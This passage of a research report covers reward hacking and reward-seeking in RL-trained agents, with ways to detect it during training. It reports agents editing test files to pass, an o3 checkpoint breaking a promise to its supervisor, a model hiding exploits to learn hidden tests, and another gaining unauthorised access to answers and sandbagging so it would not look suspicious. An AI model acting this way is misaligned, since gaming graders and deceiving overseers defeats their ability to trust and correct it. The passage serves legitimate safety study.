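Experiments on ensembles, groups of reward models trained for the same purpose, support both sides. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) combined several reward models conservatively, for example by using the lowest score any of them gave. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. With reinforcement learning, the conservative ensembles always reduced over-optimisation and did better than a single reward model. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented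 over-optimisation altogether.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles of reward models helped. Ensembles worked better when the models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But the policies still learned some hacks, because all the models made similar mistakes.

These results apply only partly to composite rewards. Disagreement between reward models in an ensemble is a sign of error because they all estimate the same thing, but scores for success, quality and speed are expected to differ at times. Taking the lower of run A's success and efficiency scores would give it no reward for a slow success, just as multiplying them did.

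How a new component enters the reward probably matters more than the number of components. A check that can only withhold reward makes cheating harder, though it may reject good work, whereas a component that can add reward on its own gives the agent a new way to earn it. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, for example, the agent learned to repeat tests because of the judge's score.

### Agents that learn to seek reward as such

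An agent may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than any particular hack. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which an agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

An agent can hack a reward without seeking it. For example, it might learn to skip difficult tests simply because runs that skipped them scored well. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, an agent that wants to please the grader will act the same way as one that wants to do the task, so its behaviour won't reveal reward-seeking. Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) analyses how training selects between such motives, using a coding agent whose reward adds the number of passed tests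 to a reward model's score. An agent could score highly on that sum because it cares about working code, the tests, or the total itself.

To separate these motives, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the grader's preference as fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on that preference. Writing the preference in the prompt didn't work well, because models could recognise the situation as a test.

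They made two copies of each model. In one, the documents said that the grader preferred one option and another authority, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other copy, the preferences were swapped. If the option is using double quotes in code, the measure is

gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority prefers them

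A positive gap means the model follows the grader. The paper mostly reports gaps in log-odds so rates close to 0% or 100% remain comparable. The opposing authority is necessary because a helpful model might otherwise assume users want whatever the grader wants. Early tests without one didn't reveal which authority a model had been trained to please.

The team had trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. With the opposing authority in place, the method mostly worked on them. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Its training had been the least successful, and the original model already favoured the grader.

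The main experiment used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 models to cover three coding-style choices and every pair of four authorities. Averaged over 14 coding tests, models trained from later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly. Results for conflicts between the other authorities changed little, which suggests the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

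A second experiment tested the agent's honesty. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
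| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader valued completion changed little. Most of the gap comes from the copy that believed the grader valued honesty. It is encouraging that the model could be honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward. A task about falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

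The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by changing the test files. On one coding-style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so these models seem to have learned something broader than how to cheat by changing them.

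The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on documents could also change a model in unintended ways, though this is less likely to explain differences between checkpoints that received the same documents. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs in a way that affected its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method needed extensive adjustment and that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

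### Why reward-seeking might spread

A simple model in *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows when training would favour this habit. It divides runs into those in which the agent reasons about the reward and those in which it doesn't:

average reward = share of reward-seeking runs × their average + share of other runs × their average

Suppose 1% of runs are reward-seeking and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the rest average 0.5. The overall average is 0.502, so the reward-seeking runs score about 0.2 above it and training makes them more common. If the agent learns to do the task properly before reward-seeking becomes common, the other runs earn just as much and training no longer favors the reward-seeking ones.

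Variety matters because a skill learned in one environment may not help in another, but each new environment can reinforce the habit of asking what the grader will check. Learning to repair a spreadsheet does little for booking a flight, while that habit can help with both. In the model, a habit that starts out rarer needs more environments to take over.

These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, notably that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. The model also leaves out penalties on long reasoning. A composite reward with a token penalty would penalize the tokens an agent uses to think about the grader, which could slow the development of this habit or encourage the agent to do the same thinking in fewer words.

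*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a formal framework for the same question, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This prediction makes the argument easier to test, but it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in a particular product.

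Neither the o3 experiment nor the Olmo replication compared composite rewards with single ones. Adding reward components gives an agent more to gain from modelling its grader but also makes the grader harder to model, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Finding hacks during training

Designers can't detect a hack from the total reward, because a successful hack raises it. The easiest precaution is to log each reward component separately and count both the runs that training discards and the runs with a missing component. Composer's broken tool calls would have shown up as a rise in discarded runs.

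The log should also count what the agent does. Through monitoring, Cursor noticed that its model had stopped using every tool except the terminal. Such changes may not show up in rates. Suppose an agent edits code in 80 of 100 sessions and users keep 60 of the edits, or 75%. Later it edits in only 40 of 100 sessions and users keep 36, or 90%. The rate has risen, but users keep 24 fewer edits.

A second precaution is to keep one measure out of the reward, such as a fresh set of tests, a judge from a different model family, or grades from people. As with the second judge in *Rubric Dropout*, the warning sign is a training reward that rises while the held-out measure falls. The measure has to be different enough from the reward to catch the fault, and users' approval was not different enough in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update. The measure also becomes less useful if developers repeatedly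 use it to choose between versions, because they then select for agents that happen to do well on it.

The agent must also not be able to learn the held-out answers. Højmark and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests.

Once a developer suspects a hack, removing one component at a time can help locate its source. A full test trains a separate agent with each component removed in turn. With four components, that takes five training runs including the original, or 15 if each is run three times. Recalculating the advantages of existing runs takes less compute and is a good first step. The table does this for the slow success and the polished failure.

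| Component removed | A: slow success | C: polished failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Success | −0.85 | +1.46 |
| Quality | +0.61 | −0.40 |
| Step penalty | +0.81 | −0.38 |
| User rating | +0.51 | −0.32 |

Quality, the step penalty and the rating each help run C by a similar amount, so removing any one of them would leave part of the problem. The calculation covers only runs the agent has already produced. An agent trained without the quality score might stop writing polished reports or might find another way to get a thumbs-up.

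Numbers can show that something is wrong, but someone usually has to read runs to find out what. High-scoring runs are a good place to start because successful hacks are more common there. If 2% of all runs contain a hack but 20% of the top-scoring ones do, a reader has an 87% chance of finding at least one hack in 100 random runs and a 99% chance in only 20 top-scoring runs. A random sample is still necessary to estimate how common the hack is, and discarded runs are worth reading separately.

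Reading transcripts won't reveal every problem with capable models. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Someone who read only the highest-scoring transcripts could miss this. A model's reasoning also may not mention the grader. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training runs where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

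Højmark and colleagues suggest that their test could give early warning, since a sudden rise in the gap between grader and developer might mean that the reward has begun to favour something the developer didn't intend. Nobody has yet shown that it can detect a hack during training. A developer could save compute by testing only the conflict between grader and developer, which takes two fine-tuned models per checkpoint for each behaviour instead of all 36.
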